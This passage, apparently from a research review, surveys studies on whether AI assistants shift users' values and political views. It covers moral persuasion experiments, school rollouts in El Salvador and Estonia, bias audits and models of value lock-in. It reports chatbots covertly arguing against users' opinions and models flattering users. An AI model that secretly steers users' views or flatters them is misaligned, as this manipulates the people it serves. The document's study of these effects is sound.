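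The chatbot argued that the behavior was less immoral if the first rating was above 5, and more immoral if it was below 5. The direction was random only when the rating was exactly 5. The table gives average ratings for the 26 people who returned and whose answers had led the chatbot to argue in both directions.

| Conversation | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
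| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants did not notice the attempt to influence them.

The rule that set the chatbot's direction raises the same problem as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments on warnings. Even without persuasion, extreme first ratings tend to give way to milder ones, a pattern called regression to the mean. The chatbot always argued in the direction in which the rating was likely to move anyway. If ratings vary equally on both occasions, the expected second rating is

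average + r × (first rating − average)

where *r* is the correlation between two ratings of the same scenario without any persuasion. Taking 5.4 as the average, a first rating of 7.49 would fall to 7.10 by itself if *r* were about 0.81. A rise from 3.19 to 4.44 would require an *r* of about 0.43. People who rate the same scenario twice within ten minutes probably give similar answers, so 0.81 is believable and 0.43 much less so. Regression could therefore explain the whole move toward leniency, but probably not the whole move toward strictness.

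Teng and colleagues also emphasize that the effects grew over two weeks, but the growth was not statistically significant. The effects of persuasion usually fade, whereas regression to the mean would produce this growth, because people forget their first answers and the correlation between their first and later answers (*r*) falls.

The neutral chats alone do not rule out regression to the mean. Their average rating stayed at 5.4, but it combines scenarios with high and low first ratings, so movements toward the middle from above and below cancel out. Teng and colleagues reply that additional analyses excluded regression to the mean. Such an analysis is convincing only if it also sorts the neutral-chat scenarios by first rating, then compares low-rated scenarios with low-rated ones and high-rated with high-rated. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every scenario would have avoided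 the issue.

The two-week result is also statistically fragile. The difference between persuasive and neutral chats was only just significant (p = 0.043) when the researchers combined both directions of persuasion and removed two outliers. A judgment about one manager's behavior is closer to an attitude than to a value, despite the study's title. The chatbots had no consistent effect on how much punishment participants thought people deserved.

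### Assistants with a moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem by assigning the direction of influence at random. They built two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed them all with one of the two models, in about 49 exchanges per person, and judged them again. Two weeks later they judged them a third time, without the model.

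The researchers did not simply count utilitarian answers, because someone who approves of harming one person to save five may care about the five or may just have few objections to harm. They used a method called process dissociation, which compares dilemmas where harm produces the best outcome with similar ones where it doesn't. In the standard version, if a person rejects harm in a share *A* of cases where it doesn't produce the best outcome and a share *B* of cases where it does, then

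utilitarian inclination: U = A − B

deontological inclination: D = B ÷ (1 − U)

If a person rejects harm in 90 percent of dilemmas where it would not improve the overall outcome and in 50 percent of dilemmas where it would, their sensitivity to consequences (U) is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Their objection to harm (D) is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. This person objects strongly to harm but also responds to its consequences.

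Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the deontological model scored higher on deontological inclination than those who had talked to the utilitarian one, with an effect size of 0.90. Those who had talked to the utilitarian model scored higher on utilitarian inclination, with an effect size of 0.98. Two weeks later, the effect sizes were 0.53 and 0.73. Each model raised the inclination that matched its arguments and left the other roughly unchanged. Practice with the dilemmas would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

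In their second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that these shifts carried over to opinions on social and political policies. This brings the result closer to a change in values, because a moral inclination estimated from 20 dilemmas is more general than an opinion about one. But few people work through 20 dilemmas in one session with a model that applies the same philosophy to all of them. A school could assign a similar exercise, as philosophy teachers sometimes do.

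### How long the effects last

Researchers have found persistence mainly when somebody had given the model a position to argue.

| Study | What the model was doing | Time since the conversation | How much of the effect remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Helping people think, without taking sides | Minutes | None detectable relative to control |
| Lyu and colleagues | Reasoning from one moral theory | Two weeks | 59 percent (deontological), 74 percent (utilitarian) |
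| Teng and colleagues | Arguing against the person's first rating | About two weeks | All of it, but regression to the mean may contribute |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Arguing for a political position | One month | 36 to 42 percent |

This may be because people remember arguments and facts, whereas a change in emphasis fades as soon as they think about something else. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which a single 30-minute exercise aimed at particular values still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Short interventions can therefore affect values, but the ones that worked had people think about explicitly named values.

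The studies also measured persistence differently, which may exaggerate the contrast. Lyu and Teng's participants judged the same cases each time, so some may have remembered and repeated their previous answers. Lyu and colleagues chose a two-week gap to limit this. Rahman's participants faced a new dilemma and new questionnaire items, which was a harder test because the shift had to carry over to a different situation.

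None of these follow-ups lasted longer than about a month, whereas some effects of schooling were still visible years or decades later. Only one of these experiments has tested a slight bias repeated over many conversations, which would be the closest equivalent to years of lessons.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

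Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. As in Teng's experiment, the chatbot argued against people's existing opinions. But here the groups without covert argument started with the same mix of opinions, so regression to the mean should have affected every group equally.

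The open conversation also came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of arguments from the first week. This timing alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

The policy had to come up before the covert chatbot could argue about it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish two steps in persuasion: people have to receive a message, and then they have to accept it. A simple version is

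average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

Survey experiments pay people to have the conversation, so the share reached is nearly 1. The average observed for covert arguments could reflect a strong effect on a few participants or a weak effect on many. If the arguments were as effective as the open conversation, they reached only about 9 percent of participants, because 0.09 × 0.36 is about 0.03. If they reached half of the participants, they moved each of them by only about 0.07, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

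Both probably played a part. Most people don't ask a chatbot about economic policy every week, and an argument slipped into an answer about something else has less room for the facts that made Hackenburg's models persuasive. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political debate.

Other writers had already noticed the gap between laboratory results and events outside the laboratory. In September 2026, Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepted the experimental evidence but argued that turning it into real influence may be harder. Eight days before the field experiment appeared, Tadepalli (2026) went further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its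 effects should be visible by now. This argument is reasonable for elections, where somebody is trying to win by a certain date, but weaker for slow changes in values, which could go on for years without an obvious event to mark them.

The field experiment is reassuring about a covert campaign on one issue, but an assistant's default values can affect conversations on many subjects. An assistant that gives slightly more weight to achievement than to tradition could do so in advice about jobs, weddings, children or retirement. People ask about these much more often than about any single policy.

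A shift of 0.034 standard deviations is small by the standards of political campaigns, but not compared with the effect of a new curriculum. In the earlier example of cohort replacement, the curriculum moved the population by only 0.005 standard deviations a year, so it would need almost seven years to produce the same shift. An assistant could do so in eight weeks only if every adult used it, it pushed them all in the same direction, and the effect lasted. The covert chatbot pushed people in opposite directions, because it argued against both supporters and opponents of the policy.

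### The missing comparison

All three groups in the field experiment used a chatbot. This was the right design for measuring covert argument, but it removes any effect of the chatbot's default values:

covert group = effect of default values + effect of covert argument

unmodified group = effect of default values

Subtracting the second line from the first isolates the effect of the covert argument. If eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot had moved everyone 0.2 standard deviations toward personal focus, the comparison would still have given 0.034 for the policy. To measure the effect of the defaults, researchers would need a group that used no chatbot.

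The studies of values and morality have a similar gap, since none included an AI-free group. Rahman's control group read text written by the same three models, Lyu's participants all talked to one of two models, and Teng used the same underlying model for the neutral and persuasive conversations. Participants in all three studies answered questions before using the AI, so the researchers could track changes. But they can't tell how much people would have changed anyway, and Rahman's control group shows that such drift is possible.

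*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares people who had no conversation with people who talked to a model that gave information and people whose model was instructed to argue for a side. The informational conversations had no detectable effect on political views, and the result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Conversations in which the model argued for a side had a clear effect. Influence rose steadily from no conversation to informational conversation to explicit argument, so ordinary answers may move people toward a model's own political position, but only by a very small amount per conversation.

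This evidence is compatible with Rahman's. An informational answer about a policy left political opinions almost unchanged, while a balanced discussion of a personal dilemma temporarily changed priorities. People often have settled political opinions, but few have already decided whether a stranger should take a job in another city. Audits that Rahman and colleagues cite find that commercial models' answers reflect the values of educated people in rich Western countries. A lasting default effect, if there is one, may therefore be easier to find in personal advice than in politics, and in countries whose values differ more from the models'. No experiment has yet followed people with and without an assistant for long enough to check.

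### Do assistants depolarize?

Researchers also disagree about whether assistants bring political opponents closer together or harden their views. Most of the evidence that assistants moderate people's views comes from models instructed to persuade. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, models tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues including housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their opinions for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen opinions failed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 percent of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI that argued for it.

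The asymmetry may arise partly because people who already hold a firm view have little room to become more confident. They have also probably heard their own side's arguments before, whereas the other side's may be new to them. Even if two people both become less confident in their views, they can still disagree and vote for opposing parties.

Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested whether moderating people's attitudes also improves relations between opponents. Persuasive AI messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on their democratic goodwill toward the other side. Interactive conversation was not much more persuasive than a single generic message, which differs from the findings of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The moderating effect may therefore come simply from reading opposing arguments, which a newspaper column can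 also provide.

One reason to doubt that assistants reduce polarization is that they may tend to agree with users unless told to argue. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots statements of opinion, and all five tended to agree, though not equally. People who hear their own views repeated back to them might become more certain, as critics have long feared about social media. However, the study did not measure any change in users, and the chatbots it tested are now more than two years old.

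In a small experiment reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people each discussed a topic with one of three chatbots. One always disagreed with them, one supported their view, and one gave both sides, as many assistants are supposed to do on politics. Fifty-nine percent of those with the disagreeing chatbot changed their opinion, compared with 33 percent with the supportive one and 31 percent with the balanced one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

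Disagreement therefore seems to cause most of the change in values, and an ordinary assistant rarely disagrees with users unless they ask it to. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid disagreement, since people can stop using an assistant that keeps contradicting them. A school or government that chose an assistant for its pupils or citizens would not face the same pressure, because its users could not switch so easily.

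## Schools and governments adopt assistants, 2023 to 2026

By late 2026 El Salvador and Estonia were each bringing an assistant into public schools nationwide, and China and the United States had made rules about the values that models may express. Policies like these could give assistants some of the six levers that made school systems powerful, but they have gone less far than the announcements suggest.

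### Who sets an assistant's values

The developer mostly decides how an assistant answers. A company chooses what text to train a model on, has people or other models rate sample answers, and trains the model to give answers that score well. People from different cultures disagree widely when they rate answers, as Rahman and colleagues point out, so the company's choice of raters affects which answers the model learns to give.

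Some companies publish the rules they train their models to follow. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic released a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Both companies tell their models to be even-handed by default on contested political questions. Their rules are less neutral about how people should live. For example, both companies ask their models to respect users' right to make their own decisions, which in Schwartz's terms is closer to self-direction than to conformity or tradition.

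China's government sets limits on these choices. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies must check this with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions but no more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions concern China's political system and history, so a company can't comply just by making its model avoid politics.

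This standard is the nearest equivalent to the politics textbooks that the ministry rewrote in China, but it is a looser form of control. The textbooks gave every pupil the same sentences, while the standard only limits how competing models may answer.

The American order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and it tells developers not to deliberately build partisan judgments into their answers. But a company that sells similar models to agencies and the public has a reason to adjust both. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, report that AI companies have responded by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality.

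### What the audits find

Any such test needs a definition of neutrality. Stray and colleagues propose that a neutral answer is one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue, and about equally from each. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average approval from supporters and opponents of a policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. They discard any answer if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. Of the answers that remain, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap,

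|s₁ − s₂|

Suppose answer A scores 0.80 with supporters and 0.50 with opponents, B scores 0.68 and 0.65, and C scores 0.45 with both. The definition rules out C, even though it has no gap, because both sides prefer B. B is more neutral than A because its gap is 0.03 instead of 0.30. The definition therefore gives no credit to an answer that annoys everyone equally, as a refusal might.

Researchers had 7,434 Americans rate answers to questions from Reddit on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The raters did not know which model had written each answer. On average, the default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from the liberal side, while Grok's did not. The lean varied by issue, and most of the models leaned conservative on a few. When the researchers told GPT to write one short paragraph for each side, the two sides' approval differed by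 less than 5 percent on average. Much of the lean therefore seems to come from how companies set up their models.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested what models do when people ask for help with writing. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, they had six models write texts in Swedish, such as essays and blog posts, about 107 policy proposals, including a tax on aviation. Combining each proposal with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative) produced 148,302 responses across the six models.

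Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, although their makers are American, Chinese and French. ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often. Grok differed most from the others on topics such as migration, crime and gender. All six models were closest to the center-left Social Democrats, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for multiple comparisons.

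DeepSeek's place in this group suggests that China's rules have little effect on many of the views a language model expresses, at least on questions unrelated to Communist Party rule. The similarity also matters for models of cultural transmission in which children copy role models. People who use different assistants may still hear much the same thing, even though no ministry coordinates these companies.

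The evidence on Grok is less consistent. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares xAI's online encyclopedia with Wikipedia, cites one evaluation that placed Grok with the left-leaning majority of models and another in which it was the only right-leaning model of eight. Different tests and versions of Grok could explain the conflicting results.

All of these audits concern policies, and views on policies are closer to attitudes than to values. Rahman and colleagues cite research on values in which models kept a Western outlook even when researchers reworded or translated the questions or had the model play a different person. But in real conversations, the values a model expresses depend on the task and partly mirror the user's own. A model's default values may therefore reach users in a much weaker form than questionnaires suggest.

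### El Salvador's AI tutors

On December 11, 2025, xAI, the company that makes Grok, announced an agreement with El Salvador's government to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years (xAI, 2025). The company promised tutoring that follows the curriculum and adjusts to each student's pace. Earlier that year, Newsday reported that xAI had removed posts by Grok that appeared to praise Adolf Hitler.

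By September 2026, AI tutors had reached about a fifth of that number of schools. *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) reports that President Nayib Bukele said a pilot in 171 schools had expanded to more than 1,000 and would cover every public school within 18 months, or by around March 2028, a few months after xAI's original deadline. In October, *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026) put the program's goal at about 500,000 students, half the number xAI had announced.

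It is unclear how much of this tutoring runs on Grok. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) lists Grok alongside two other suppliers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. The wider reform began with ten schools in 2024. The pilot started before the agreement with xAI, since it had been running for just over a year when Bukele announced its results. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, nevertheless wrote in August 2026 that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador".

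Bukele's main claim was that the pilot schools had matched the German and Swedish averages in reading, mathematics and science. The 1,198 students who took the test came from schools that already had the reform. The World Bank, which supports the program, cautioned that the results do not represent the whole country. The schools also received teacher training, new materials and better internet connections, and Bukele himself said the tutors did not deserve all the credit.

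Even a large effect on test scores would not be evidence that a tutor changes pupils' values. A tutor that explains fractions has few chances to favor achievement over tradition. It would have more chances if it taught history or civics, or if pupils began to ask it about their own lives. El Salvador still comes closest to compulsion, because the government is choosing the tutor instead of the children's parents. The program that the World Bank (2026) approved in March covers grades 2 to 11, so some of the children are only seven or eight.

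A smaller project in Peru involves conversations closer to those that changed people's priorities in Rahman's experiment. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026), about 4,500 students in their last year of secondary school in Lima have had an AI mathematics tutor and career coach since March 2026. Anthropic and Microsoft are among the partners. Career advice often involves a choice between personal success and staying close to family, which many students have to make at this age.

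### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's program has more safeguards and relies less on compulsion. Under AI Leap, which began in 2025, upper secondary students get an app that OpenAI built on ChatGPT with researchers from the University of Tartu. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that, unlike the ordinary version, the app responds to a request for an essay on the Greek gods by first asking what the essay is for and how much time the student has. Developers test the app against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, such as whether it gets students to explain their reasoning and catch their own mistakes.

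The criteria concern how the app teaches, not which opinions it expresses. When members of the Irish parliament asked about quality control, the program's chief operations officer, Laura Kalda, replied, "We don't control the answers", according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. She said students learn to check the answers themselves. By contrast, French school inspectors in 1835 had to make sure that teachers used only approved books.

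Far more students have access to the app than use it. The pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. The students got access in late January 2026, after a change in the law. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week, so fewer than one in five eligible students were weekly users. In May, Education Minister Kristina Kallas said about half of the 20,000 were using it, according to Fintech Baltic. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* says that ChatGPT Edu "reaches" over 20,000 students, a figure that seems to count everyone with access.

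Schools can decline to take part, and teachers and students decide how much to use the app. Adoption has been uneven. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), based on interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools, reports that people at some schools did not know how to create an account. The program expanded to vocational and basic schools in September 2026, but Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that basic school pupils still cannot use the app. For now, the program is focusing on training their teachers.

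The program's foundation commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to study what could go wrong. The AI Leap Risk Assessment lists twelve risks, which it treats as possibilities rather than predictions. One is "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign company passes on values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Others are a weaker relationship between students and teachers, and harm to the Estonian language and culture. The assessment also warns that an app built entirely in Estonia might be less capable and less secure, so a small country may have to choose between a better app and one it controls.

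The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a large randomized trial of the app in Estonia, with the first findings due in late 2026. Its stated outcomes are learning, motivation, persistence, study strategies and self-regulation, but not values. Including Schwartz's questionnaire would have added little to the trial's cost and could have produced the first good evidence on values.

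### Teenagers without a program

Most teenagers already use assistants, so governments do not need to introduce them. In early 2024, a year before AI Leap, 90 percent of Estonian upper secondary students had used AI for learning, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). Ten months later, 47 percent of teachers in the same study had still never used AI in their work. AI Leap was partly meant to give students an alternative to the commercial products they had chosen themselves.

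In a Pew Research Center survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in the United States in the fall of 2025, 64 percent used chatbots, and about three in ten did so every day. ChatGPT was the most popular, with 59 percent using it, while 23 percent used Gemini. Many people therefore start using assistants well before the age of 30, after which Kiley and Vaisey found less lasting change in some views. It is still unknown whether early use has a larger effect on values, because the experiments on values and moral judgments did not compare teenagers with adults.

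### Grades and jobs

Schools and employers have begun to reward people for using assistants. Ohio State University has made AI skills part of every undergraduate's education, starting with the class of 2029. In April 2025 the head of the software company Shopify told employees that using AI well was now a basic expectation and would count in their performance reviews.

These rewards are for skill, not for the approved answers that East German and Chinese schools rewarded. Nobody gets a better grade for sharing Claude's view of migration. Some teachers even punish students who hand in an assistant's words as their own.

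Rewards for using AI assistants can still increase people's exposure to them, much as jobs for French speakers gave villagers a reason to learn French. But if an AI tutor prepared students for an exam, most of the influence on them would come from whoever wrote the curriculum.

### Which languages assistants serve

Assistants work best in languages with a lot of text to learn from, but the gap between these and other languages has narrowed. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it answered 85.5 percent of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test in English but only 62 percent in Telugu, an Indian language with more than 80 million speakers. On a similar test in August 2025, GPT-5 scored about 90 percent in French and Hindi and about 80 percent in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. Such tests measure knowledge and are weak evidence of whether a model writes naturally or understands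 local customs.

The remaining gap gives speakers of smaller languages a reason to ask their questions in English. There is little direct evidence that it makes them switch, and even less that it reduces how much they speak their own language at home. An assistant puts far less pressure on them than a French village school did, because it usually replies in whatever language the user writes. Estonia uses this flexibility to protect its language by having its app answer only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

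But answers in Estonian do not necessarily reflect Estonian priorities. If models' answers still reflect a Western outlook in other languages, as the research cited by Rahman and colleagues suggests, a country can protect its language and still import an assistant's default values. In Catalonia, too, language and identity did not reliably change together.

### Questions people once asked each other

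Assistants have taken over some of teachers' work, but personal advice is a small part of what people use them for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) classified a large sample of adults' messages and found that about 10 percent asked for tutoring or teaching, while 1.9 percent concerned relationships and personal reflection. Users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 1.9 percent was nearly 50 million a day. In Pew's survey, 12 percent of American teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

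These figures do not show that assistants displaced anyone. A teenager who asks ChatGPT about an argument with a friend might otherwise have asked a parent, searched the web or asked nobody. In Bisin and Verdier's terms, the chance that parents pass on their own trait, *d*, would fall only if children talked less with their parents or took their advice less seriously. To find out, researchers would have to record children's conversations with assistants and with parents in the same families over time. There is even less evidence on whether assistants displaced clergy.

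In spring 2026, AI Leap and two youth organizations held discussions with 950 students at 18 Estonian schools. The students said most often that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026). They may still turn to an assistant late at night, when no teacher is available.

### Choice and flattery

Competition limits how much any one company can influence people's values, since a user who finds ChatGPT too liberal can try Grok. But competition preserves a variety of views only if the products differ and people know how they differ. In Sweden, switching among Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral would have made little difference on most issues. Users of slanted writing assistants mostly did not notice the slant.

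If people chose assistants that agreed with them, the population's values might split instead of shifting in one direction. Stray's study makes this seem less likely, because answers that presented both sides lost less than 10 percent in approval, on average, compared with answers that took the rater's side. But participants rated single answers and did not choose a product to use for months. A small preference for agreement could matter more when switching is free.

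One assistant can adapt to people with different views, so companies don't need separate products to please them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. The company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. The update and its withdrawal also showed how quickly a developer can change the behavior of an assistant with hundreds of millions of users.

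Milder flattery is common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly.

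Flattery probably weakens the influence of an assistant's default values on users who do not already share them, because an assistant that agrees with a traditionalist does little to make them less traditional. But telling everyone they are right may also push people in the same direction, toward their own interests and away from compromise. That would resemble the shift toward personal focus in Rahman's experiment, although nobody has shown that flattery caused that shift.

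People can also stop using AI assistants, although assistants may become hard to avoid at work. For now, most adults can use one for practical tasks such as spreadsheets and ask a friend for advice on personal matters such as their marriage.

The table rates each lever for most users and gives the place or group where it is strongest.

| Lever | For most users | Strongest case |
|---|---|---|
| Control of content | Partial: each company sets its own defaults, though many are similar | China, where the state sets limits for all public services |
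| Compulsion | Absent | El Salvador, where the government is putting AI tutors in public schools |
| Exposure in youth | Present: most teenagers surveyed already use assistants | Estonia, where 90 percent of upper secondary students had used AI for learning by early 2024 |
| Rewards for compliance | Partial: schools and employers reward use, not agreement | Workplaces that count AI use in performance reviews |
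| Choice of language | Partial: better service in large languages, but no clear evidence that users switch | Speakers of languages with little text to train on |
| Displacement of rival teachers | Partial: common for schoolwork, less so for personal advice | Teenagers who ask a chatbot for emotional support |

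## What models predict for decades of use

No experiment has followed users of AI assistants for a generation, so researchers use models to study decades of use. They write down rules for how people's values change from one period to the next, then calculate the long-term result. Such models can show which quantities matter most, but researchers still have to measure those quantities.

### Assistants that remember their users

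Some assistants keep a record of what a user cares about and adapt their answers to it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model what happens when that record is out of date. They are most concerned about value lock-in, in which values stop adapting because the systems people rely on keep reflecting earlier values back to them.

In their model, *V* is a user's values, *M* is the assistant's record of them, and *E* is the set of values that would suit current conditions. The full version adds the influence of friends and some random exploration. Without those, the changes in each period are

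change in V = a(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = k(V − M)

The assistant moves the user's values toward the record with strength *a*, and experience moves them toward current conditions with strength *w*. The record moves toward the user's values at rate *k*.

Suppose that conditions move steadily at speed *v*. Eventually the user and the record move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The record can keep up only if it trails the user by v/k, so in every period the assistant drags the user back by a × v/k. Experience has to make up for this drag and also move the user forward by *v*, which requires w(E − V) = v + av/k. The user therefore lags behind conditions by

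lag = v(1 + a/k)/w

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same result. With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the lag is 0.1 without an assistant. An assistant with a = 0.2 and k = 0.05 raises it to 0.5. If each period is a year, the user's values fit the conditions of 50 years ago instead of 10 years ago. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Situation | Lag | Years behind |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1 | 10 |
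| Assistant whose record updates slowly (k = 0.05) | 0.5 | 50 |
| Assistant whose record updates faster (k = 0.2) | 0.2 | 20 |
| Slow record, and half of what the user learns about the world comes through the assistant | 1.2 | 120 |

The last row uses an extension of the model in which the assistant filters the user's view of current conditions. This filtering increases the influence of the record and reduces the influence of experience.

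Even with a lag of 50 years, the user's values still change as fast as conditions do, so they are delayed but not completely locked in. Values also catch up after a sudden change. With the slow record, a user would close half of the gap in about 26 periods, compared with 7 without an assistant, and nine tenths of it in about 134 periods, compared with 23. In one simulation, a population under a strong pull (a = 0.5) stayed far from the new conditions until the run ended, while one under a weak pull (a = 0.1) recovered quickly. But the researchers also prove that the basic model is stable, so the effect of the shock would have worn off eventually.

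The danger is greater if conditions themselves depend on what people value. Laws and institutions tend to follow public opinion, so a population that changes slowly also gives its institutions less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions respond to the population's average values at rate *r*, the speed of change falls from *v* to

v ÷ [1 + (r/w)(1 + a/k)]

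If r = 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, society changes at half its potential speed without assistants and at a sixth with them, so assistants would cut the pace of change by two thirds.

Users might not notice, because in the model people rely on an assistant as long as its record resembles their own values, whether or not either suits current conditions. In the example, the record is only 0.2 behind the user's values. At the researchers' standard setting for how much a mismatch puts people off, users would still use the assistant 82 percent of the time. Flattery would raise this percentage by hiding the mismatch.

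The obvious remedy is to update the record faster. Tomašev and colleagues also simulate an assistant that weakens its own influence on a user whose values don't suit current conditions. This works best if the record also updates faster. Otherwise the old record pulls the user back once the assistant's influence returns. A real assistant would also need some way to tell which values suit current conditions, and they suggest only that developers would have to use indirect signals.

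### What the lag formula assumes

The model treats *E* as the right place to be. By this standard, a German who rejected Nazi norms in 1935 was poorly adapted, and an assistant that kept returning people to their earlier values would have done harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that attachment to old values could protect people against an erosion of human rights. Lagging behind a change is therefore harmful only when the change is for the better. Their proof that a stronger pull always leaves people worse off assumes that *E* is right and that the assistant offers nothing that helps people adapt.

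The formula also assumes that conditions keep changing in one direction. In the standard simulations, conditions change in random directions, so people can catch up whenever a change reverses.

The model's most serious omission for predictions about decades is that nobody is born or dies. The full lag takes longer than a lifetime to build up. A person who started with the ordinary lag of 0.1 and used the slow assistant for 60 years would reach about 0.33, not the full 0.5. Young people would start with no record for the assistant to hold them to. Because new cohorts would keep replacing old ones, the model probably overstates the long-run effect of personal records.

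Finally, the pull stays equally strong however little people use the assistant. In reality, somebody who stopped using it would escape its direct influence.

### One default for everyone

A young person without a record would still encounter the assistant's default values. To model these, replace the personal record with a fixed position *A* that is the same for all users. Values stop moving when the two pulls cancel, at

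V = (aA + wE)/(a + w)

With illustrative values of a = 0.05 and w = 0.1, people settle a third of the way from the score their circumstances alone would produce to the assistant's default. Suppose that three people would otherwise score 2, 3 and 4 on tradition, and that the default is 6. They settle at about 3.3, 4 and 4.7. The shared default shifts the average from 3 to 4 and also brings people closer together, reducing the gap between the highest and lowest scores by a third, from 2 to 1.33.

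When conditions stand still, each personal record eventually matches its user and stops pulling on their values. A fixed default keeps pulling. If conditions keep changing under a fixed default, people's values move only two thirds as far as their circumstances do, and the gap between them grows without limit. This growing gap is closer to value lock-in than anything the basic model produces with personal records.

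Real assistants combine the two. In an extension by Tomašev and colleagues, the record moves toward the user at rate *k* and toward the developer's values at rate *c*. The default then pulls on the user with strength *a* × *c*/(*k* + *c*), where *a* is the pull of a fixed default alone. If the two rates are equal, the pull is half of *a*.

People also influence one another, which reduces the differences between groups and leaves less for an assistant's default to remove. Suppose two groups' circumstances favor values of +1 and −1, and the assistant's default is 0. If the groups have no contact, they settle at +1 and −1 without the assistant, and at +0.67 and −0.67 with a default pull of 0.05, which reduces the difference by a third. If they have contact of strength 0.05, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5 without the assistant, and at +0.4 and −0.4 with the same default pull, which reduces the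 difference by a fifth.

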